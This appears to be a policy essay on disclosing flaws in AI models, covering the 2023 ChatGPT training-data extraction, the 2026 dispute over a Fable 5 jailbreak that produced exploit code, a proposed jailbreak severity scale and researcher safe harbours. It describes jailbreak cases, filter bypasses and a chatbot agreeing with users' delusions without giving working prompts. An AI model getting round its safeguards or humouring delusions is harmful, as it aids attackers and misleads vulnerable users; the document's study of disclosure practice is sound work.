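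The remaining exception is for developers that don't cooperate. Transluce may publish without advance notice if the developer lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This could cover the many AI vendors that Piao and colleagues found had no public channel for reports, although few of them provide models.

There is a good case for this exception. A private warning can expose a researcher to legal threats, and developers have more reason to adopt a safe harbour if going without one has consequences. If the developer would ignore a report anyway, waiting only prolongs the harm. But the lack of a safe harbour has no bearing on how dangerous the flaw is, and early publication mostly hurts users who have never read the company's policy. For a serious vulnerability, warning the developer through an intermediary such as CERT/CC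 would be better than giving no warning.

### A disclosure from 2023

The best-documented example of coordinated publication for a language model involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI has long since replaced. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that outsiders could make ChatGPT repeat text from its training data. They spent about $200 and recovered over ten thousand passages. Some of ChatGPT's output contained real people's contact details.

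*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's own account, says that one of them noticed strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July, their first analysis showed that some of the output matched a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the details with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent early drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

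The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and from several universities. They said they published mainly because they believed it was safe by then and would bring necessary attention to the security of training data and the limits of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave. They especially wanted to warn people not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without "extreme safeguards".

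That warning was useful whether or not OpenAI fixed anything. A hospital planning to train a chatbot on patient records, for example, could have changed its plans. But because of the 90-day wait, anyone who made such a decision in September or October did so without the warning. The team evidently thought the wait was justified to keep a working attack on personal data out of circulation. That seems right, though a brief early notice that ChatGPT could leak training data might have partly served both aims.

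By early August, about a month after the first discovery, several other researchers had independently found the underlying trick but hadn't realised that the output was training data. If one of them had, the embargo would have protected far fewer people. The case supports limiting how long finders should wait, even when the developer is cooperating.

The researchers also pointed out that OpenAI could easily block their particular attack without fixing the underlying vulnerability: the model had memorised its training data, and other attacks might exploit that. The Decoder reported that the vulnerability had been mitigated, but its reporter could still get results from a copy of the model on Microsoft's Azure cloud after publication. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment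 and recover thousands of training examples. If the researchers had waited for a complete fix, they might never have published.

### When the details stay dangerous

The small model assumes a fix ends the harm, which isn't true of information that stays dangerous, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A finder who publishes answers containing such information adds *b* permanently, regardless of any deadline or fix. Transluce's exception for dangerous information covers details that would enable CBRN weapons, child sexual abuse material, and other content that would mainly benefit malicious actors.

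Transluce may also give a developer more detail than it gives the public. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Publishing the test prompts could make misuse easier. It could also make the test less reliable, because it would be hard to rule out that a developer had trained its model on the prompts.

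A finder can apply the cost model separately to each piece of what she knows. The fact that a model failed adds little to *b*, the prompt that worked adds much more, and the model's answers add even more. She might therefore publish the fact of the failure before the fix, publish the prompt long after the fix, if ever, and destroy the answers once the lab has confirmed the problem.

Withholding details does make her claim harder to check. A reader has to trust that the answers were really dangerous, and a lab may say that they weren't. Access for authorised reviewers helps with this, provided that the lab doesn't choose all the reviewers. (How to judge the severity of a jailbreak is a separate dispute.)

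### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The model's developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, whose hosts can send a fix to everyone. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove a faulty model, which stops many casual users from finding it, but people who already have copies keep them. So *θ* in the honeypot study's formula may never get close to 1.

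Developers of open-weight models also can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). They therefore have little way to observe *a*, and the finder won't learn much by asking them.

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model is therefore usually in the same position as someone who finds a flaw that can't be fixed. She should compare the harm users could avoid if warned with the harm attackers would add, and expect both to continue for years. This is why Transluce's exception for dangerous information applies "especially" to open-weight models.

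For ordinary jailbreaks, though, *b* may be small, because attackers can more easily remove the safeguards by altering the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have already modified this way. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that a person could now do it from a phone. Keeping a jailbreak prompt secret protects few people if anyone can download a version of the model that never refuses.

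The largest open-weight models are a partial exception. Running and modifying them takes expensive hardware and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But a prompt that works on a company's hosted copy could help an attacker who lacks both the hardware and the expertise. The finder could tell the host, which can add a filter or withdraw the model from its service.

Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model can do a lot of good by warning businesses that build products on the model. These businesses inherit the flaw, and they can test for it, add protection or choose another model only if they hear about it. The developer may not know who they are, so when a flaw mainly hurts these businesses and their customers, public notice may be the only way to reach them all. A finder might still tell the developer first, to give it time to prepare a corrected version and advice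 for users.

Reporting a flaw is most useful before release. *Can Open Be Too Open?* concludes that developers must check such a model in advance on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw at that stage can still prevent the harm, but a week after release it may only be possible to limit the harm.

### Does secrecy mislead customers?

During a long embargo, people keep using a product without knowing it is faulty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that current secrecy prevents the public and policymakers from seeing how much misuse occurs and how quickly labs respond. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers therefore has little way to compare how often each lab's safeguards fail or how long the fixes take.

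Models differ in how well they resist harmful prompts. The Spokesman-Review describes tests by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which prompts aimed at producing misinformation succeeded every time against chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek, and over 80% of the time against those from Google and OpenAI. None of these results is reassuring, and newer models may do better or worse. But a buyer concerned about misinformation would want to see the results, and could use them without seeing the prompts.

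The objection is weak when a security vulnerability can be fixed quickly. Customers lose some time if they learn about the leaked conversations two weeks later, once the lab has closed the leak, but an announcement on the first day might let anyone who reads it see their conversations. The objection is stronger if the lab has no fix after two months, because people are still typing secrets into the chatbot, believing that nobody else can read them.

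A customer's choice of model protects other people less directly when the flaw is a jailbreak, because criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards even if cautious businesses switch to a safer one. Regulators, insurers and large buyers are best placed to use the information, since they can demand improvements. They mostly need to know how often jailbreaks succeed, how serious they are and how long each lab takes to stop them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish these figures for each model. Labs could publish their own in the meantime, and those that stop jailbreaks quickly would presumably want to.

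The objection is strongest for behavioural flaws, because the person harmed is often the customer, who may have no other way to learn about the flaw. If the lab has no specific fix for the delusions, keeping our finder's figures private for 60 days protects hardly anyone except the lab.

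## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

Usually the lab decides how serious a jailbreak of its own model is, and a reporter who disagrees has nowhere to appeal. In June 2026 the US government overruled a lab for the first time, treating a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a threat to national security when Anthropic thought it was minor. The two had no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, but labs would still be scoring reports about their own models.

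### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at hacking. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

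Within two days, researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

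On Friday the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

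Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend for talks, which had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos again, under terms described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks innocent requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

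### Four accounts of one report

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. He said a "highly credible" partner that both sides trusted had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant response.

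Other officials were harsher. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's attitude, and the article said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat.

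Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it's hard to tell whether Anthropic refused. The letter doesn't help much, because it gave no reason the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

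Amazon has said the least in public. It said that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter himself, though both accounts could be true. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, so he may not have wanted action against Anthropic alone.

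Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The company's later tests supported this, since all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic also argued that no lab could release a new model if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks.

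The government had tolerated worse jailbreaks in other models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. No export controls followed. An official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they weren't as capable as Mythos. That reason is coherent, but it justifies the order only if the jailbreak that prompted it gave people access to those greater capabilities.

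Anthropic's tests don't completely settle this. Amazon's researchers had used software with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. The tests show that the technique produced nothing special on those targets, but learning the most it could do would require trying it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. Anthropic also describes the behaviour as routine defensive work, yet its list of riskier tasks that Fable should refuse includes developing exploits. Its best answer is that this exploit was easy enough for a much weaker model.

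The fourth account comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that nobody had bypassed a safeguard, because the model was only doing what software defenders need it to do. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. The letter is strong support for her conclusion about the controls but weaker support for her reading of the report, since she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it.

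Moussouris's claim that there was no bypass is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own explanation. Anthropic says Fable's filters were supposed to block this kind of task as a precaution, so the technique did get past a safeguard, though perhaps one that was stricter than necessary. Kahn adds that attackers could use the same process to find vulnerabilities. Moussouris was more accurate about the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic blocked the technique, but ordinary programmers now run into the filter more often.

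Her review didn't persuade the administration. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and Willison (2026) reports on his software blog that she says Anthropic isn't paying her. But Anthropic had picked her, which made her findings easier for the administration to dismiss.

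### Pliny's two announcements

The Amazon report described one of at least two disputed jailbreaks of Fable 5. Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator online claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson says that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic determined that Fable hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained general information already public.

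Others were less impressed by Fable's defences. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, reports that people bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bounty programme founded by Mozilla, worked on Fable from the first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous the 11 were.

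The quarrel was partly about what "jailbreak" means. Under the spokesperson's definition, a jailbreak must give meaningful help with serious harm. Three weeks later, Anthropic's post on the return of Fable used a wider definition, which counted a prompt as a "minor" jailbreak if it got the model to do a probably harmless task it should have refused. Some of what Pliny posted might qualify by that standard. Anthropic would presumably still have rated it very low, and saying so would have been more useful than denying that it was a jailbreak.

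In July Pliny announced that he was withholding another finding because he feared it would lead to more bans. His fear was understandable, since the government had just removed a model from the market over something that Anthropic and many security experts considered trivial. But if he kept the finding from Anthropic as well, the company couldn't fix it, and someone less scrupulous might find it too.

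Labs could react in the same way. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warning that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. People are more likely to report problems if they can predict roughly how others will respond, and that requires some agreement on which jailbreaks are serious.

### How the scale works

Anthropic outlined the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft a few days later. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

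| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
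| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The person scoring the jailbreak adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration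 of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is a CJS-0.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is a CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This keeps a lab from treating a well-known but useless jailbreak as an emergency. Amazon's finding would also be a CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

Anthropic can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known problems.

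The draft uses Log4Shell to show how a score depends on timing. Log4Shell was a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a component that many programs use to log their activity. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool could have done so then. The attacker would gain a great deal, so the jailbreak gets a high capability score. If the same jailbreak got the model to do exactly the same thing today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability score would be zero, and the jailbreak would be a CJS-0.

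The example also shows why Anthropic needs to be able to raise a jailbreak's level. A jailbreak that worked only on Log4Shell would get zero for breadth, even in 2021, and that could make its total score far too low for the danger it posed. Anthropic's example of an output that would justify a higher level is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, and Log4Shell fit that description almost exactly in 2021.

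The draft doesn't specify whether a lab may rescore a jailbreak after its first assessment. Suppose a lab rates one CJS-3 and can't fix it for a year, by which time free tools can do what the jailbroken model does. If the lab may rescore it, the rule against lowering a level protects the rating only until the next assessment. Otherwise, the lab will go on treating an obsolete finding as urgent.

Measuring against existing tools makes sense for anyone deciding what to fix first, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities probably won't cause extra attacks. But a lab also lowers the measured severity of jailbreaks in its later models when it releases capable models with weak safeguards, because those count as existing tools. Five of the eight models Anthropic used for comparison in the exploit test were its own.

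The comparison should also be with what other models do without a jailbreak. Otherwise two labs could each excuse a dangerous flaw by pointing to the same flaw in the other's model. Anthropic made this comparison in its June statement, but the draft doesn't require it.

The scale is also limited to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so our finder couldn't use it to rate a jailbreak that helps with fraud or the chatbot's habit of agreeing with delusions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot poses a different risk from the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic's four axes don't distinguish between the two.

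### Publishing a jailbreak makes it score higher

Publication alone can raise a jailbreak's score because discoverability is one of the axes. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as the one for capability gain does, and a jailbreak scores 3, 2 and 2 on the three axes other than discoverability. If posting it raises its discoverability from 0 to 4, its total rises from 7 to 11.

It is reasonable for a measure of current danger to rise when a jailbreak becomes public, because more people can use it and the lab should respond faster. But the same score is a poor measure of the quality of a lab's safeguards or the value of a report. A lab that binds every tester to an NDA would have lower scores than one that lets testers publish, even if its safeguards were equally weak. And if a bounty paid by CJS level, a reporter could increase her reward by leaking her own finding.

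The zero for confidential findings is also too generous. Under the draft, a jailbreak can score zero either because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. So a trick that anyone might find by accident could score zero as long as the one person known to have found it keeps it secret. Others may well find it too, as in 2023, when several researchers independently found the trick that made ChatGPT repeat its training data. The lab also has to decide which reporters to trust, and the draft includes no test for that.

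One remedy would be to record two scores. The first would describe the jailbreak itself, including how hard it would be for somebody else to find, and wouldn't change after publication. Outsiders could use it to compare safeguards. The second would describe the current danger and would rise with publication, and a lab could use it to decide how quickly to act.

CNAS proposes a rival scale with a similar problem. It judges a jailbreak by its universality, its depth (whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent), the danger of the resulting information, and its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Diffusion also rises when a jailbreak is published. Including depth improves on Anthropic's draft, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less useful for a long attack. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the government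 to make the assessment.

### Who should check the score?

Anthropic wrote its scale with other companies that build or invest in AI models. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author expects the scale to face the same doubts about credibility, and would prefer that an outside body take over the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he isn't neutral either, though his argument doesn't depend on which outside body takes over.

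Labs have reasons to score jailbreaks low. A high level may oblige them to act quickly, alarm customers and attract regulators. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent low scoring, because it applies only after someone has scored the axes. A lab can reach a low level by choosing low scores. The capability gain score matters most, because a zero there ends the assessment. The lab picks the models to compare with and the tasks to test them on when it justifies a zero.

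There is no evidence that Anthropic has abused this. It named the models it used in the Fable case, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI rated the safeguards as a whole, which isn't a second opinion on any one jailbreak, and a government laboratory won't examine most findings.

Having the government score jailbreaks, as CNAS suggests, would remove the lab's conflict of interest but could introduce another. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency, one of the two bodies that CNAS wants as assessors, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. CNAS is right that the government needs a regular process. In June it had none, and officials reportedly wanted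 safeguards that nobody could bypass. An assessor with that standard will find every jailbreak serious. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt, which would make that standard impossible to meet.

A published rubric and an independent appeal would avoid relying entirely on either the lab or the reporter. Anthropic has published a draft rubric and asked for criticism, which is more than most labs have done. *Quantifying the Unruly* had already described 0DIN's system for scoring jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. With a public rubric, a reporter can score her jailbreak before submitting it and, if the lab's score differs, see which axis they disagree about. She can then make a specific complaint, such as "You gave me zero for capability gain, but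 the models you compared can't do this task", which is much more useful than "this is serious".

She would then need someone to appeal to, perhaps a few reviewers whom labs and outside researchers had both accepted in advance. They would see the jailbreak in confidence, repeat the lab's comparisons, try some harder tasks, and publish the score for each axis but not the prompt. This might have helped in June. Moussouris was well qualified, but Anthropic chose her in the middle of a crisis. Officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had already agreed to.

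Labs have good reason to fix a dangerous jailbreak before arguing about its score, since it may need a response within hours and appeals can be slow. They can still allow an appeal afterwards. Each extra reviewer is another person who might leak the technique, which is a real risk, especially for biology, but labs already share such findings with bounty participants and government testers under confidentiality terms.

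A more practical difficulty is the number of appeals. Many people who send in a jailbreak probably think it is important, and a free appeal would encourage most of them to try again. Reviewers could limit appeals to findings where the reporter shows a specific error, for example by pointing to a task that none of the comparison models can do. There may also be too few qualified reviewers with no ties to a lab, a bounty programme or the government.

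Labs can also search their usage records, which outside reviewers can't do. When Anthropic examined Pliny's claim, it searched recent usage for signs that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material out of Fable, and found none. But these records mostly show whether people have exploited a jailbreak so far, and a lab could summarize them for reviewers without handing over users' conversations.

After June, labs may worry most that the government will treat a published high score as grounds for another ban. A lab could then lose its product by grading itself honestly and avoid a ban by grading leniently. An independent appeal would reduce the advantage of lenient grading, but it couldn't stop the government from overreacting to an accurate score. Officials would have to commit in advance to a response for each severity level to prevent that. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity,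 with options ranging from patching the particular jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

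## Does following the rules protect a researcher from bans and lawsuits?

People who look for security vulnerabilities at Anthropic or OpenAI are reasonably well protected from lawsuits if they follow the rules. People who test models for jailbreaks are less protected, and a lab that has promised not to sue someone may still suspend their account.

### A ban, a lawsuit or a prosecution

A lab can suspend an account in minutes without going to court. This can be a serious loss for an AI researcher, who may need the same account for the rest of her work.

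A lawsuit takes a lab more effort than a ban, but it could sue for breach of its terms of service or under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that labs could use both laws against people who test their models, but acknowledges that applying the CFAA to attacks on a model is legally complicated.

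Serious violations of either law can also be crimes. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, so a lab can't promise a researcher that nobody will prosecute her.

Suspensions are the best documented of the three. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Their main example of a legal threat involving generative AI comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. In response, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company's lawsuit, which is quite different from suing an academic over a jailbreak.

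### When the test itself breaks the rules

A usage policy is a lab's list of things people may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans deliberately bypassing the models' guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. It also bans asking for methods of suicide. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot would give those methods to someone in danger has to ask for them, perhaps hundreds of times if she wants to report how often the chatbot gives them. Anthropic's monitoring would show a user repeatedly asking for something forbidden.

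Yet Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, which hardly anyone could do without first jailbreaking a model. This invitation to send in results doesn't clearly give our finder permission to run the test. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) covers only contracts with government customers and doesn't mention researchers.

The usage policy does permit security research on other people's systems if the owner agrees or a bug bounty covers it. Anthropic also says that running into one of its filters isn't in itself a violation. Cybersecurity and life science professionals can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, which helps if their ordinary work sets off the filters but doesn't obviously authorise them to attack the filters.

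If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit her access, or close her account. A banned user isn't allowed to open a new account or borrow someone else's, so a researcher whom Anthropic bans by mistake can't keep using its models without breaking this rule.

The safest way to test Claude for jailbreaks is to join one of Anthropic's jailbreak programmes. Anthropic describes its biology programme as a "legitimate channel", and participants presumably have the authorisation that the usage policy requires. A researcher whose work falls outside those programmes could email Anthropic for permission before starting, and keep the reply.

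Our finder's work on delusions is probably the least risky of her three projects, because Anthropic's policy doesn't obviously forbid telling a chatbot something false about yourself and recording its answers.

### Reading Anthropic's safe harbour closely

Anthropic's disclosure policy includes a two-sentence safe harbour. Anthropic won't take legal action against a researcher over her research if she makes a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy, which Anthropic judges "in our sole determination". She loses this protection if she attaches conditions to her report, or uses threats or extortion.

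The promise applies only to research that the policy covers, and Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The promise therefore covers our finder's work on the leaked conversations but not on the jailbreak. Anthropic seems very unlikely to sue someone for sending in a finding it had asked for, and the publicity would be terrible, but she would be relying on the company's good sense.

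Even for the leak, Anthropic alone decides whether she acted in good faith. It generally presumes she did if she meets a list of conditions. She may not attack other people's accounts, keep any data she collects, or exploit the vulnerability more than is necessary to prove it exists.

She should be fine if she demonstrates the leak with two accounts of her own. If she sees a stranger's conversation by accident, the policy still covers her as long as she reports it and keeps no copy. If she then opens ten more conversations to see how far the leak extends, Anthropic could decide that she has gone too far. She might call that careful testing, since an engineer would want to know whether the leak affects one user or all of them, but she would have no one to appeal to.

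A company can't list every form of bad faith in advance, so it has some reason to want this discretion, but it could meet that need by promising to judge researchers by a reasonable, published standard. Longpre and colleagues called the companies' discretion over good faith the most important thing to change, and criticised Anthropic and Meta for it by name. Anthropic kept the wording when it updated its policy in February 2025, and it was still there in June 2026.

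The safe harbour also makes no promise about accounts, so Anthropic could keep to it and still ban the researcher. It binds only Anthropic, so a user whose conversation she had read could still sue her.

### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's safe harbour is wider. As of November 2025, its bounty page offered protection for "model issues research", including research on jailbreaks, if it followed OpenAI's rules. OpenAI first extended the safe harbour beyond security in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. The researchers welcomed the change but thought it was still unclear which activities it protected.

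Some of that uncertainty remained in the later version. OpenAI told researchers to test only in-scope systems, but it also called problems with a model's answers "strictly out of scope". Read literally, this could remove the protection from everyone who studies jailbreaks. A more sensible reading is that jailbreaks don't qualify for the bounty but people may still study them, since otherwise the promise about model issues would have no effect. OpenAI also said that the bounty policy takes precedence over any conflicting agreement, so a researcher could argue that it overrides a ban in the usage policy.

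OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek, so the safe harbour probably applies there too.

As of February 2025, Google's bounty rules contained no promise not to sue researchers and required only that testing "must not violate any law". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans getting around safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking Google's rules. Google "may" make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or when the public benefit is large enough. In its 2024 post on AI bounties, Google told researchers that this policy and the bounty rules complement each other, and that the exceptions let journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through feedback buttons. A researcher still can't be sure in advance that Google will make an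 exception for her.

She may also have more to lose at Google. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google looks for attempts to circumvent safety protections, and may restrict a user's whole Google account after repeated violations. For many people, that account holds years of email and photographs. Users can now appeal, whereas Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Google in early 2024. But Google advises people to create a separate account before they test anything, because it can't guarantee that it will restore a disabled one.

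Anthropic similarly requires participants in its public bounty to create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne username. This makes it easier for staff to recognise testers before suspending them.

Google's lack of a written promise is a little surprising, since it has put money and effort into protecting researchers elsewhere. Axios' *Legal and lobbying aid arrives for cybersecurity researchers* (2023) describes two initiatives that Google backed to defend good-faith researchers from legal threats and give them a say in policy. One of them, the Hacking Policy Council, later asked governments to extend legal protection to people who red-team AI.

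### What researchers asked for in 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a lab would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure policy. The lab would treat their research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the lab would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

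The second commitment, called a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The lab would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers who follow its rules, let them appeal against suspensions, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Both commitments would cover any flaw in a model, including answers that the usage policy forbids. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep vulnerabilities confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

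The paper's evidence that researchers need a safe harbour is suggestive but thin, and comes mostly from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. People described waiting to see what happened to others before starting their own work, choosing milder attacks than the ones they thought mattered most, and sharing results only with close contacts. Some researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the labs, as Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, and a safe harbour can't do much about that.

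The only suspension the paper describes in detail involves Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, found that the generator reproduced copyrighted images and lost his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warned people who knowingly infringe copyright in a way that costs it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

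Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check whether those researchers had followed the rules, or how common such suspensions are. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But Longpre and colleagues spoke only to people who had chosen to do safety research, so they may have underestimated the problem by missing anyone the rules had scared off altogether.

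More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that some AI companies liked the idea, but several indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until a government made them.

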